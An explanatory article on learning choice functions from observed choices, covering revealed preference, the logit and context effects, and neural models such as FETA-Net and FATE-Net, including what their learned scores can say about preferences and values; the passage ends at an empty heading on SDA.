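# Learning choice functions from observed choices, and what they show about values

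## Choice functions, utility and context effects

A choice function is a rule that takes a set of options and returns the option or options that a person picks from it. Economists have studied these rules since Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s, mainly to determine when a person's choices are consistent and when they fit a ranking of the options from best to worst. Transport planners and market researchers use a probabilistic version to forecast which train, car or product people will choose. More recently, computer scientists have trained neural networks to learn choice functions from past choices. These networks usually give each option a score, but a score that predicts purchases well may not measure what the buyer prefers, and it may be even further from what the buyer would consider good on reflection.

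### Menus and records of choice

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion, also called a choice task or a choice set in machine-learning papers. A choice function C assigns to every menu A a chosen subset C(A) of A, usually defined to contain at least one option. In single choice, which economists call discrete choice, the chosen subset always has exactly one member, as when a commuter takes the car or the bus. In subset choice it can have any size, as when someone selects three flights out of ten to look at more closely.

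Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Learning Choice Functions*, describe the training data for such a function as a list of pairs, each holding a menu and the subset that someone picked from it. Every option enters as a list of numbers, such as a flight's price and length, and the chosen subset as a string of ones and zeros with one digit per option. A small example comes from Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*. An imaginary customer, Alice, tastes cupcakes that differ only in their butter content, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks her favourites. Three of her choices make three records:

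| Menu (butter content) | Chosen subset | As ones and zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0 1 1 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 1 1 1 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 0 1 |

The order of options in a menu carries no information, so reordering them should not change which ones a model predicts will be chosen. Permutation-invariant architectures such as FETA-Net and FATE-Net, which Pfannschmidt and colleagues designed to predict chosen subsets, build in this property.

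The records don't show why Alice picked all three cupcakes from the second menu. She may like them equally, she may be unable to rank them because one tastes better and another is softer, or she may be buying for friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences* describes a test that could distinguish indifference from incomparability. An observer adds a small bonus to one of two options that the person has picked together. Someone who was indifferent should now pick only the improved option, whereas someone who could not compare the two may still pick both. Records of menus and choices seldom include such a follow-up, and the test assumes the observer knows that the person wants the bonus.

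Deciding what counts as one choice takes judgement. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, imagines a man who eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday at the same cafeteria. An analyst could record this as three separate choices from one menu, one choice of a subset of three dishes, or one choice of a three-day plan.

A set of n options yields 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty menus, or 1,023 for ten options and over a million for twenty. When the set is large, any dataset covers only a small fraction of these menus, so learning a choice function requires assumptions about what would be chosen from the rest. The oldest such assumption is that one fixed ranking determines all the choices.

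### Revealed preference, from Samuelson to Sen

The economists who founded modern demand theory in the 1870s used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain. By the middle of the twentieth century, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*, their successors had dropped amounts of feeling and kept only rankings. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed dropping mental states too and starting from choices, which anyone can observe. Under this approach, called revealed preference, if a person takes x when y was available, the economist infers that the person likes x at least as much as y.

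Samuelson stated his consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, for shoppers with a budget. Suppose apples and loaves cost 1 each and a shopper buys four apples and two loaves for 6. She could have bought two apples and three loaves for 5, so she has revealed a preference for the first basket. If she later buys the second basket, the axiom requires that she could no longer afford the first. This holds if apples then cost 2 and loaves 1, because the first basket costs 10 and she spends only 7 on the second. If apples cost 1 and loaves 2, both baskets cost 8, and buying the second would contradict her earlier choice.

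Arrow later suggested extending the theory from budgets to all finite menus, which makes it much simpler. Under the weak axiom, a person who picks x from a menu that contains y cannot then pick y but not x from another menu that contains both. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the axiom is equivalent to two simpler conditions, which he called alpha and beta. Both compare a menu A with a larger menu B that includes everything in A.

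- **Alpha:** if x ∈ A ⊆ B and x ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(A). An option picked from the large menu is also picked from any smaller menu that still contains it.
- **Beta:** if A ⊆ B, x and y ∈ C(A), and y ∈ C(B), then x ∈ C(B). Two options picked together from the small menu stand or fall together on the large one.

Someone who picks x from {x, y, z} but y from {x, y} breaks alpha. A guest who takes an apple when there is other fruit, but leaves the last apple in the bowl, breaks it out of politeness rather than confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates beta with restaurants. Some friends on foot pick X and Y as equally good, then discover that they have a car and can reach two more. Beta requires that if X is still among their picks, Y is too.

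Beta is a stronger condition than it looks, because it treats options picked together as equals. Suppose each cupcake has one score for taste and another for softness, and Alice picks every cupcake that no other cupcake beats on both. From cupcakes scoring (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1), she picks both. If a third cupcake scoring (1.1, 0.1) is added, it beats the first on both scores but not the second, so she stops picking the first and still picks the second. Her choices violate beta even though she applied the same coherent rule both times.

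Suppose C returns at least one option from every non-empty finite menu. Then alpha and beta both hold if and only if there is a single complete and transitive ordering R, read "at least as good as", such that for every menu A, C(A) consists of the options in A that are at least as good as everything else in A. R is complete if it compares any two options, and transitive if x R y and y R z together imply x R z.

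An ordering of this kind produces choices that satisfy alpha and beta. For the converse, define x R y to mean that the person picks x, perhaps together with y, from the menu {x, y}. The person picks something from every pair, so R is complete. To show that R is transitive, suppose x R y and y R z. If the person picks z from {x, y, z}, then by alpha they also pick z from {y, z}, alongside y, so by beta they pick y from the triple too. If they pick y from the triple, the same argument applied to {x, y} shows that they also pick x. They pick at least one of the three, so in every case they pick x. By alpha they then pick x from {x, z}, so x R z.

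R also reproduces the choices from larger menus. By alpha, a pick from A is also a pick from every pair in A that contains it, so it is at least as good as everything in A. Conversely, let x be an option in A that is at least as good as everything in A, and take any option y that the person picks from A. By alpha, y is a pick from {x, y}. Because x is at least as good as y, x is also a pick from that pair, so x is in C(A) by beta.

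The argument needs choices from all pairs and all triples, and real records rarely include them all. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives three observations that satisfy alpha and beta but fit no transitive ordering: x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Neither condition applies, since none of the three menus contains another. For incomplete data, economists therefore use a stronger test, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, which rules out cycles. If a chain of choices shows x to be at least as good as y, the person cannot also pick y and reject x when both are available.

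Dean points out that records of single picks raise the opposite problem. If the theory allows indifference, it fits any set of picks, because the person might like every option equally. The theory becomes testable only if the analyst rules out indifference or adds another assumption, such as that shoppers always prefer a little more of something. The ordering inferred from revealed preference therefore depends partly on what the analyst assumed.

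### From rankings to utilities

If the set of options is finite, a utility function u can represent any complete and transitive ordering by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for better-ranked options. The person then picks the option on the menu with the highest utility. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so utilities of 1, 2 and 3 describe the same choices as 1, 2 and 1,000.

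Picking the option with the highest utility works when a person chooses only one. For subsets, Pfannschmidt and colleagues consider a rule where the person picks every option whose utility exceeds a threshold t. This allows chosen subsets of any size, but Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, object that whether an option is picked then doesn't depend on the other options on the menu. If no option's utility exceeds t, the person picks nothing. They propose instead giving each option several utilities and picking the options that no other option dominates, which is the rule that led Alice to break beta.

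Neither rule allows for the fact that people facing the same menu twice often choose differently. Random utility models cover this by adding noise. Each option's utility is a systematic part u(x) plus a random part, drawn afresh on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Gaussian noise gives the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's work of 1927. Independent noise from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, gives the multinomial logit, the workhorse of the field:

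P(x | A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)), where the sum runs over all options y in the menu A.

Machine-learning researchers call this formula the softmax. If two options have utilities 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the first is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or about 73%.

Choices cannot reveal the zero point of these utilities. Adding a constant k to every u multiplies each exponential by exp(k), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. The lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives* show this in an estimated model with one coefficient for each of four levels of comfort. With "very comfortable" set to 0, "comfortable" is −0.919 and "not comfortable" is −2.128. With "comfortable" set to 0 instead, "very comfortable" is 0.918 and "not comfortable" is −1.210. The model fits equally well either way, and the gaps between the coefficients are the same up to rounding. Economists say that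 the data identify the differences between utilities but not their levels, where "identify" means to determine uniquely given the model.

The unit of utility is also a convention. *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, a text on discrete choice, multiplies every utility inside the exponential by a factor μ. Doubling all utilities and halving μ leaves every probability unchanged. Choice data can't distinguish a person with large utilities from one with little noise, so a larger gap in estimated utility need not mean a stronger feeling.

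### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Divide the logit probability of x by that of y on the same menu. The two fractions share a denominator, which cancels:

P(x | A) / P(y | A) = exp(u(x) − u(y)).

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to the rest of the menu, so the odds between two options are the same whatever else is on offer. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the condition and derived the formula from it, as Rodríguez explains in his notes on the logit. The name causes confusion because the mathematician John Nash had earlier used it for what Sen called alpha, which concerns the options a person picks rather than the odds of picking them.

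Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives a version of a standard example in which the condition fails. A traveller can go by car or by bus, and the two take equally long, so they have the same utility and the logit gives each a probability of one half. If there are instead two buses, one red and one blue, that differ only in colour, all three options have the same utility and the logit gives each one third. But hardly anyone would give up a car because buses come in a second colour, so most people would expect the car to keep its 50% and each bus to get 25%. The logit wrongly predicts that adding the second colour raises bus travel from half of all trips to two thirds.

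The logit goes wrong here because it treats the random parts of the options' utilities as independent. A traveller who dislikes buses for some reason missing from the data dislikes the red one and the blue one alike, so the random parts of the two buses' utilities are correlated. According to the guidance on choosing a model in the manual for Stata, a widely used statistics package, only models whose errors are independent across options have the IIA property. Nested logit models relax the independence assumption by grouping similar options, so that the two buses compete more closely with each other than with the car.

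### Context effects and regularity

In the bus example, the traveller's tastes stay fixed, and a better model of the noise corrects the forecast. In a context effect, another departure from the logit, the other options on the menu change how appealing two options are relative to each other. Pfannschmidt and colleagues call a choice function context-dependent if the person picks x and not y from one menu, but y and not x from another, when both menus contain x and y. No single ranking of the options can produce both choices.

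For choice probabilities, a condition called regularity separates mild cases from severe ones. It requires that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option already there, so if x ∈ A ⊆ B, then P(x | A) ≥ P(x | B). The intuitive answer to the bus problem violates IIA, because the odds of car against blue bus go from 1:1 to 2:1, but it satisfies regularity, because neither existing option becomes more likely to be chosen.

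Every random utility model satisfies regularity, whatever its noise distribution, as long as an option's utility does not depend on the menu. If x has the highest utility draw in menu B, it also has the highest draw in any subset A that contains x, so x is chosen from A at least as often as from B. Data that violate regularity therefore rule out all such models.

Three context effects recur in the literature, and a made-up pair of products helps distinguish them. Product X has quality 70 and costs 30, while product Y has quality 50 and costs 20. Buyers split evenly between the two.

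The similarity effect arises when a shop adds a near copy of X. The copy takes most of its buyers from X and few from Y, so the shares might become 28% for X, 27% for the copy and 45% for Y. As in the bus problem, the odds between X and Y change, which violates IIA, but regularity still holds.

In the compromise effect, the new option is extreme, say quality 90 at a price of 40, so X becomes the middle option, which people tend to favour. Suppose X ends with 48%, Y with 32% and the new option with 20%. The odds between X and Y have moved from 1:1 to 3:2, which violates IIA, but regularity still holds because X's share has fallen from 50%. If X's share rose above 50%, regularity would fail as well.

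The attraction effect, or decoy effect, breaks both. Here the newcomer, with quality 65 at a price of 32, is worse than X in both respects, but its quality is higher than Y's. Almost nobody buys it, but it makes X look good by comparison, and X's share rises, perhaps from 50% to 58%. In the classic experiment, published in 1982 as *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto had people choose between products that traded off against each other on two attributes, with and without a decoy that was dominated by one product but not the other. Adding the decoy could raise the probability that people chose the dominating product. Since a decoy is similar to the product that dominates it, the similarity effect would imply that this product should lose the most share, but the experiment found the reverse.

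A network that gives each option one fixed score and passes the scores through a softmax cannot reproduce any of these patterns. Modellers usually address this by letting the score depend on the menu A, so that u(x) becomes u(x, A). The model can then predict decoy effects, but its scores are harder to interpret because an option's utility can now vary with the menu. Adding a constant to every score on a menu leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and that constant can now differ between menus. Comparing x's scores on two menus is therefore meaningless unless the modeller adds further restrictions.

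### Three readings of a learned score

On the least demanding reading, the score is a predictor of choice. The usual measure of how well it predicts choices the model has not seen is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option picked, averaged over all those choices. Lower values are better. A model that gives 50% to every option picked gets 0.69, and one that gives 90% gets 0.11. On this reading, it doesn't matter that the scores have no natural zero, or that two networks with quite different scores predict equally well.

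Reading the score as a measure of preference assumes that the person has a preference, as a state of mind, and that the choice followed from it. Border remarks that one can choose by tossing a coin. Dean remarks that the bottle he buys in a large wine shop is almost certainly not his favourite in the shop, since he has not looked at them all. His choice reveals at most a preference among the options he considered, called his consideration set. Dean concludes that "she chose x, so she prefers x" holds if a particular model of how she chooses is correct, so revealed preference is not a truism. Predicting her choices well gives that model some support, but other models may predict the same choices and imply different preferences.

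On the most ambitious reading, the score measures value, meaning what a person holds to be good or worth pursuing on reflection. Consistent choices are no evidence for this reading. Border describes someone with a great fear of odd numbers who ranks $2 above $1,001 and $1,001 above $1. These choices satisfy alpha and beta, and a network would learn them easily. Sen argued in 1977 that people also choose out of commitment, for instance to a tradition or a moral rule, and not only for their own welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this that a preference can serve as a judgement of welfare or as the basis of choice, but not as both at once. One response is to count only the preferences a person would have after calm and fully informed deliberation, but the encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work those out from the person's actual preferences and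 circumstances.

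## FETA-Net and FATE-Net: predicting which subset is chosen

A network must take the whole menu as input for an option's utility to depend on the other options, and ordinary networks are badly suited to this. Their input has a fixed length. Three flights with four features each make 12 numbers and ten flights make 40, so a network built for one menu cannot take the other. Padding short menus with blanks solves this, but the output can still change with the order in which the options are listed. Ten flights can be listed in 3,628,800 orders, and an ordinary network would have to learn from examples that they all describe the same menu.

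### Networks that take a set as input

A function of a list is permutation-invariant if reordering the list does not change the output. The average price on a menu is an example. A function is permutation-equivariant if reordering the list reorders the output in the same way. A choice model's scores should be equivariant. If flights listed as a, b, c get the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.35, then the same flights listed as c, a, b should get 0.35, 0.6 and 0.5.

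Deep Sets, an architecture that Manzil Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, achieves invariance with a simple form:

f(A) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), where the sum runs over all options x in the menu A.

The network φ turns each option into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. The model then sums or averages the embeddings and passes the result to a second network, ρ. Addition ignores order and works for any number of terms. To get one score per option, a modeller can run ρ once for each option on the menu, giving it that option's own features along with the sum.

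Zaheer and colleagues also proved a representation theorem. If the possible options are countable, so that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, then every permutation-invariant function of finite menus has this form. The proof uses a code that lets the menu be recovered from the sum. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of their 2019 paper, uses a similar code with averages. It assigns each option its own prime number and takes the logarithm of the prime as the embedding. If a, b, c and d have the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the menu {a, b, c} has the average ln(30)/3 = 1.134 and {a, b, d} has ln(42)/3 = 1.246. No two menus share an average, because a whole number factors into primes in only one way, so the second network can in principle map each average to the right answer for its menu.

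A trained network is unlikely to find such a code, since the look-up would have to distinguish averages that differ only slightly. The code also fails when features vary continuously and both networks are continuous functions. In 2019 Edward Wagstaff and colleagues proved that, in this case, the form can represent every continuous invariant function exactly only if the embedding has at least as many numbers as the largest menu has options. This holds even if each option has only one feature, and even for a function as simple as the maximum.

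The Set Transformer, which Juho Lee and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the plain sum with attention. For each option, the network uses a learned comparison to give every option on the menu a weight, then updates the first option's representation with the weighted average. These updates are equivariant because the network receives no information about positions in the list. Stacking several layers lets the comparison of two options depend on the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the menu's size. Lee and colleagues reduced this growth by routing the comparisons through a small, fixed number of learned summary vectors.

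### Scoring an option in its context

Karlson Pfannschmidt, Pritha Gupta and Eyke Hüllermeier developed FETA-Net and FATE-Net for ranking in 2018 and adapted them to choice in 2019, around the same time that Deep Sets and the Set Transformer appeared. They write the utility of an option x as U(x, C), where the context C is the other options on the menu.

FETA stands for "first evaluate, then aggregate". It calculates the utility in three steps:

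1. One network gives x a score U₀(x) that ignores the context.
2. A second network scores x beside each other option y, which gives U₁(x, y).
3. The model averages these pair scores and adds the average to U₀(x).

The formula is U(x, C) = U₀(x) + (1/|C|) Σ U₁(x, y), where the sum runs over all y in C and |C| is the number of options in C. A high U₁(x, y) means that having y in the set makes x more likely to be chosen. It doesn't necessarily mean that x is better than y, and U₁(x, y) and U₁(y, x) can both be high.

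FATE, "first aggregate, then evaluate", reverses the order. It embeds every option, averages the embeddings into one summary of the menu, and then scores each option x from its own features and the summary. In a small example from the journal version, options a, b, c and d have the embeddings 1, 2, 3 and 6. The summary is 2 for {a, b, c} and 3 for {a, b, d}, so the scoring function can score a above b in the first menu and b above a in the second. Strictly, the summary should leave out the option being scored, but FATE-Net includes it so that it can use one summary for the whole menu.

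FETA-Net and FATE-Net implement these designs as neural networks. FETA-Net applies the same pair network to every pair of options, and FATE-Net applies the same embedding and scoring networks to every option. This weight sharing makes the scores equivariant and lets the networks accept menus of any size.

Even with weight sharing, FETA-Net takes more computation than FATE-Net on large menus. Its pair network returns both the number for x beside y and the number for y beside x, so it needs one pass per pair. A menu of 30 options has 435 pairs, while FATE-Net needs only 30 embeddings and 30 scores. The largest menu in the experiments, a list of 1,831 documents, has about 1.7 million pairs.

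### A worked example with four options

The 2019 paper illustrates FETA with these scores. Each row gives one option's score alone, then its score beside each of the others.

| Option | U₀ | beside a | beside b | beside c | beside d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.0 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | – |

On the menu {a, b, c}, the pair scores of a are 0.6 and 0.4. Their average is 0.5, so the utility of a is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.5 for b and 0.35 for c. On {a, b, d}, the utilities are 0.4 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.35 for d. With a threshold of 0.52, the model picks only a from the first menu and only b from the second, so replacing c with d reverses the choice between a and b.

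The printed calculation contains two slips. Pfannschmidt and colleagues add up the pair scores where their formula averages them, which gives b a score of 0.9 on the second menu. They also set the threshold at 0.9 and require a score above it, so b would not be chosen. The journal version uses new numbers, averages the pair scores correctly and accepts a score equal to the threshold.

Smaller menus from the same table show how far the model departs from a fixed ranking. The model picks only a from {a, b}, where a has utility 0.7 and b has 0.2. Adding d makes it pick only b. This breaks Sen's condition alpha, because the model picks b from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one. It picks nothing from {c, d}, because the utilities are 0.4 and 0.5.

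### What the two designs can represent

Pfannschmidt and colleagues use the prime-number code to prove that FATE can represent any choice function on a countable set of options. The average identifies the menu, so the scoring function can give 1 to every option in the correct subset and 0 to the rest. A threshold of one half then selects that subset.

FETA cannot represent every choice function once there are seven or more options. The proof considers menus of four that contain a and b. On the menu {a, b, p, q}, the lead of a over b has the form K + g(p) + g(q). K collects everything that involves only a and b, and g(p) measures how much p helps a more than it helps b. Suppose someone picks a from {a, b, c, x} and from {a, b, c, y}, but b from {a, b, x, y}. Then:

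- K + g(c) + g(x) > 0
- K + g(c) + g(y) > 0
- K + g(x) + g(y) < 0

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives K + 2g(c) > 0. Suppose the same person does the reverse with two other options x′ and y′, picking b whenever c is available and a when it is not. The same steps give K + 2g(c) < 0, a contradiction. FETA cannot produce both patterns because c contributes the same amount to a's lead over b whichever fourth option is offered with it. A version of FETA that also scored triples could drop this restriction, but it would take more computation.

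The restriction may help in practice, because a model flexible enough to fit any pattern can also fit noise. Pfannschmidt and colleagues expect FETA to do well where choices depend on comparisons between pairs of options, and FATE where they depend on a property of the whole menu, such as its centre.

### Training the networks and setting the threshold

For subset choice, both networks learn by minimising the binary cross-entropy, which treats each option on the menu as a separate yes-or-no prediction. An option with score U adds log(1 + exp(U)) − U to the loss if the person picked it, and log(1 + exp(U)) if not. An option with a score of 2 therefore adds 0.13 to the loss if they picked it and 2.13 if they didn't. For single choice, the networks use a hinge loss, which is zero only if the picked option outscores every other by at least 1.

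After training, the researchers try different thresholds on menus kept out of training and keep the one with the highest F1-measure. F1 is twice the number of options that the predicted and true subsets share, divided by the sum of the subsets' sizes, so a perfect prediction scores 1. If a person picked two hotels and the model predicts three, one of them correctly, F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

The same threshold applies to every menu. Each option's score depends on the other options in the menu, so Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier's objection that a threshold ignores the rest of the menu does not apply here.

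### Results on constructed tasks

The main comparison is with RankNet, a neural network that gives each option a fixed utility whatever else is on the menu. RankNet gets the same threshold tuning, so a large gap suggests that context matters for the task. The table gives F1 scores for subset choice from the 2019 paper by Pfannschmidt and colleagues and, after the slash, from their journal version. The last column gives the 2021 score for predicting that the person picks every option.

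| Task | FETA-Net | FATE-Net | RankNet | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto front, 2 features | 0.942 / 0.942 | 0.913 / 0.912 | 0.612 / 0.612 | 0.232 |
| Pareto front, 5 features | – / 0.826 | – / 0.904 | – / 0.859 | 0.775 |
| MNIST-Unique | 0.963 / 0.963 | 0.973 / 0.973 | 0.562 / 0.562 | 0.562 |
| MNIST-Mode | 0.809 / 0.809 | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.597 / 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Expedia hotels | 0.181 / 0.186 | 0.197 / 0.198 | 0.164 / 0.167 | 0.106 |
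| LETOR MQ2007 | 0.455 / 0.477 | 0.462 / 0.470 | 0.427 / 0.427 | 0.421 |
| LETOR MQ2008 | 0.547 / 0.537 | 0.545 / 0.540 | 0.477 / 0.461 | 0.424 |

In the Pareto task, each menu holds 30 random points, and the correct subset contains every point that no other point dominates. The networks were trained on 10,000 menus and tested on 100,000 new ones. With two features, FETA-Net predicted the exact subset on 68% of menus, FATE-Net on 51% and RankNet on 6%. In theory, FETA can solve this task perfectly. If U₁(x, y) is −1 when y dominates x and 0 otherwise, undominated points have a utility of 0 and all others have −1/29 or less.

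The same solution works with five features, but FETA-Net scored below RankNet on that version. Evidently, a model that can represent a choice function won't necessarily learn it. Pfannschmidt and colleagues attribute the narrower gaps between models on this version to a point's distance from the centre being a better indicator of whether it is undominated, so a fixed utility works fairly well. Most points also belong in the subset, which is why predicting that every point is chosen scores 0.775.

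The result was similar on the medoid task, where the model must pick the point with the smallest total distance to the others. FETA can represent this rule exactly. An obvious approximation for FATE is to pick the point closest to the average of all points, which gives the correct answer on 89.6% of menus. FATE-Net was still more accurate, with 88.1% correct against 84.6% for FETA-Net and 53.1% for RankNet.

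Each menu in the MNIST tasks contains ten images of handwritten digits. In MNIST-Unique, the correct subset contains the digits that appear only once, and in MNIST-Mode, it contains all copies of the most frequent digit. RankNet did no better than predicting that every image is chosen, which is expected because a seven is no more likely to be unique than a three.

FETA-Net's weaker result on MNIST-Mode probably reflects the limit on what it can represent. Three copies of a digit belong in the subset if no other digit appears four times. To check this, a model has to compare the other images with one another, but FETA only compares each of them with the image it is scoring. The result on the single-choice version of the task, where the model picks one image of the most frequent digit, fits this explanation. The model needs no threshold there, only a higher score for more frequent digits, and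 FETA-Net got 90.8% right in the journal version of the paper, against 66.9% for FATE-Net.

In 2019 both networks scored just under 30% on that task. The improvement may be due to network size, since the later experiments tried networks with up to 1,024 units per layer, while FETA-Net previously had at most 40. The experiments for the journal version took about 11,400 GPU hours in total.

FATE-Net can also need more parameters than FETA-Net for the same task. Both were trained on a simplified version of the unique-digit task, with a stream of new menus and about 2,850 parameters per network. FETA-Net reached 100% accuracy within 100 passes, while FATE-Net stalled at slightly over 60%. With 5,985 parameters and up to 400 passes, FATE-Net solved the task too.

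### Results on hotels, documents and sushi

The gains are much smaller on datasets that weren't built for these experiments. Expedia, a travel site, released records of 399,344 hotel searches, each showing 5 to 38 hotels. The correct subset contains the hotels the user clicked on or booked. In the journal version, FATE-Net achieved an F1 of 0.198, compared with 0.167 for RankNet and 0.201 for SDA, another context-dependent network.

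Even this advantage depends on the measure. Pfannschmidt and colleagues also report AUC, the probability that a model scores a random clicked hotel above a random unclicked one. RankNet had the best AUC, 0.716, against 0.707 for FATE-Net and 0.688 for FETA-Net. In the 2019 experiments, FATE-Net had led on this measure, with 0.737 against 0.718. These results are little evidence that context helps much to rank these hotels, though it may help to decide how many to include.

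LETOR is a benchmark for search engines. The documents labelled relevant to a query count as chosen. The fairest comparison is with PairwiseSVM, a linear model that beat RankNet. In the journal version, FATE-Net scored 0.470 on MQ2007 and 0.540 on MQ2008, against 0.453 and 0.526 for PairwiseSVM. PairwiseSVM's own results varied by about 0.02 from one split of the data to the next, so FATE-Net's leads are slight.

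The third dataset comes from a survey in which 5,000 people ranked types of sushi. The model has to predict a person's favourite out of ten types. FATE-Net was right in 32.2% of cases, FETA-Net in 29.5%, RankNet in 27.2% and a multinomial logit in 27.1%. But the survey asked for rankings, and the researchers treated the top-ranked type as the "choice". The LETOR labels are not choices from a menu either, so only Expedia, of the three datasets, records what people did when faced with a set of options.

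Pfannschmidt and colleagues suggest that the gains may be small because context effects are weak in these data or because their networks fail to capture them. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Neither paper tests an attention model such as the Set Transformer, and such a test might have shown whether a more flexible network captures more context effects.

### Menus of unfamiliar size

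A model that accepts menus of any size may still predict poorly on some of them. In 2019 Pfannschmidt and colleagues trained single-choice models on menus of 10 options and tested them on menus of 3 to 20. They corrected accuracy for guessing, so that a random guess scores 0 at every menu size. On the unique-digit task, FETA-Net kept almost the same accuracy at all sizes. FATE-Net did well on menus with fewer than 10 options, but its accuracy dropped suddenly on menus with more than 10.

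The averaging step is a likely reason. On a menu of 20, a digit that appears twice makes up a tenth of the average, as a unique digit did on the training menus. FATE-Net has no direct way to tell the two cases apart, because the average doesn't show how many options went into it. FETA-Net can score an image by how often it matches another, and a unique digit has no matches on a menu of any size.

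The journal version replaces this test with the medoid task, on which both FETA-Net and RankNet became more accurate as menus grew. With more points, the medoid lies closer to the centre of the space, where a fixed utility can find it. On a second task, choosing the point that adds most to the area covered by all the points, every model became less accurate as menus grew, but FETA-Net and FATE-Net declined more slowly than most. Pfannschmidt and colleagues conclude that both networks generalise "very well to unseen task sizes". The earlier result is a reason to doubt that this holds for FATE-Net on every task.

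### Pareto-embedding: several utilities for each option

The Pareto-embedding of Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier predicts subsets without a threshold or a utility that changes with the menu. A network learns several utilities for each option, and the model picks every option that no other option on the menu dominates, as Alice did with her cupcakes. One option dominates another if it is at least as high on all utilities and higher on at least one.

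The training loss has two main parts. The first penalizes any option the person picked unless it beats each other option by at least 1 on some utility. The second penalizes any option the person left unless some other option beats it by at least 1 on all utilities. Suppose the network maps three options to (3, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 0), and the person picked the first two. Each picked option beats both others by at least 2 on one utility, and the first beats the third by 2 and by 1, so both parts are zero. If the third option were at (1, 2), no option would beat it by at least 1 on both utilities, and the loss would be 1.

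One smaller term keeps options with similar features close together, and accuracy fell significantly without it. Another holds the utilities near zero.

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier tested the method with two utilities on 14 artificial problems from optimisation research, with ten options per menu. They scored the model by averaging the share of correct options it picked and the share of incorrect options it left out. The model scored above the 50% expected from random picking on all 14 problems, and above 90% on five. The problems involve no human choices and their correct answers are Pareto sets, so the test shows that the network can learn such a rule where one exists.

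The method also rules out many of the patterns that FETA and FATE can produce. An option that nothing dominates on a large menu remains undominated when other options are removed, so the model always satisfies alpha. However many utilities it uses, it can't reproduce the four-option example above, where b wins on {a, b, d} and loses on {a, b}. It can't learn the unique-digit rule either, because adding a second seven to a menu should remove both sevens from the subset. That would require each seven to dominate the other, which is impossible.

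### What a utility that depends on the menu can mean

A fixed utility gives one ranking of all the options, but U(x, C) gives a separate ranking for every menu. In the four-option example, a ranks above b when c is present and below b when d is present, and nothing else in the model determines which of them the person prefers.

For subset choice, the scores do have a statistical meaning. Under the cross-entropy loss, U(x, C) is roughly the logarithm of the odds that the person picks x from that menu. Scores can therefore be compared between menus, which a softmax does not allow. If a hotel scores higher among shabby hotels than among elegant ones, the model predicts that more people will click on it in the shabby menu, though they may think no better of it. Pfannschmidt and colleagues similarly describe the score as a measure of an option's "propensity" to be chosen.

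Pfannschmidt and colleagues prove that the two parts of FETA's utility, U₀ and U₁, are not separately identified. Adding a constant to U₀(x) and subtracting it from every U₁(x, y) leaves all utilities unchanged on menus of two or more options. Although they call U₀ "a kind of inherent, context-independent utility", a fitted FETA model therefore doesn't justify reading U₀ as the person's stable preference for an option and U₁ as the influence of the menu.

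In the example, U₀ is 0.1 for a and 0.2 for b, so b looks better in itself. If we raise U₀(a) to 0.4 and lower the pair scores of a by 0.3, a looks better, although every prediction stays the same. A modeller can choose one set of scores by convention, for instance by requiring certain scores to sum to zero, but then which option looks inherently better depends on the convention.

Another proposal is that "a beside c" and "a beside d" are different options to the person, who has a consistent preference over options described this way. This is plausible for some choices, as with the guest who would take an apple but not the last one. But redescribing options this way makes any set of choices consistent, including mistakes and the effects of a decoy. It supports a claim about preference only if there is independent reason to think the person cares about the difference between the two menus,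 and the scores do not provide one.

In the digit tasks, FATE-Net gives a seven a high utility when it is the only seven on the menu and a low one when there are two. FATE-Net has learned a rule that the researchers wrote down, so these utilities don't represent anyone's preferences. The network would fit a record of human choices with the same equations and the same loss.

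## Set-dependent aggregation on flight, hotel and news clicks

Set-dependent aggregation (SDA) is the network that scored slightly above FATE-Net on Expedia's hotels. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer designed it to predict which single option people click in large online logs (*Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, 2019). Like FETA-Net and FATE-Net, SDA uses utilities that depend on the menu, but it builds them from ideas in behavioural economics about how people compare options.

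### Scores, reference points and loss aversion

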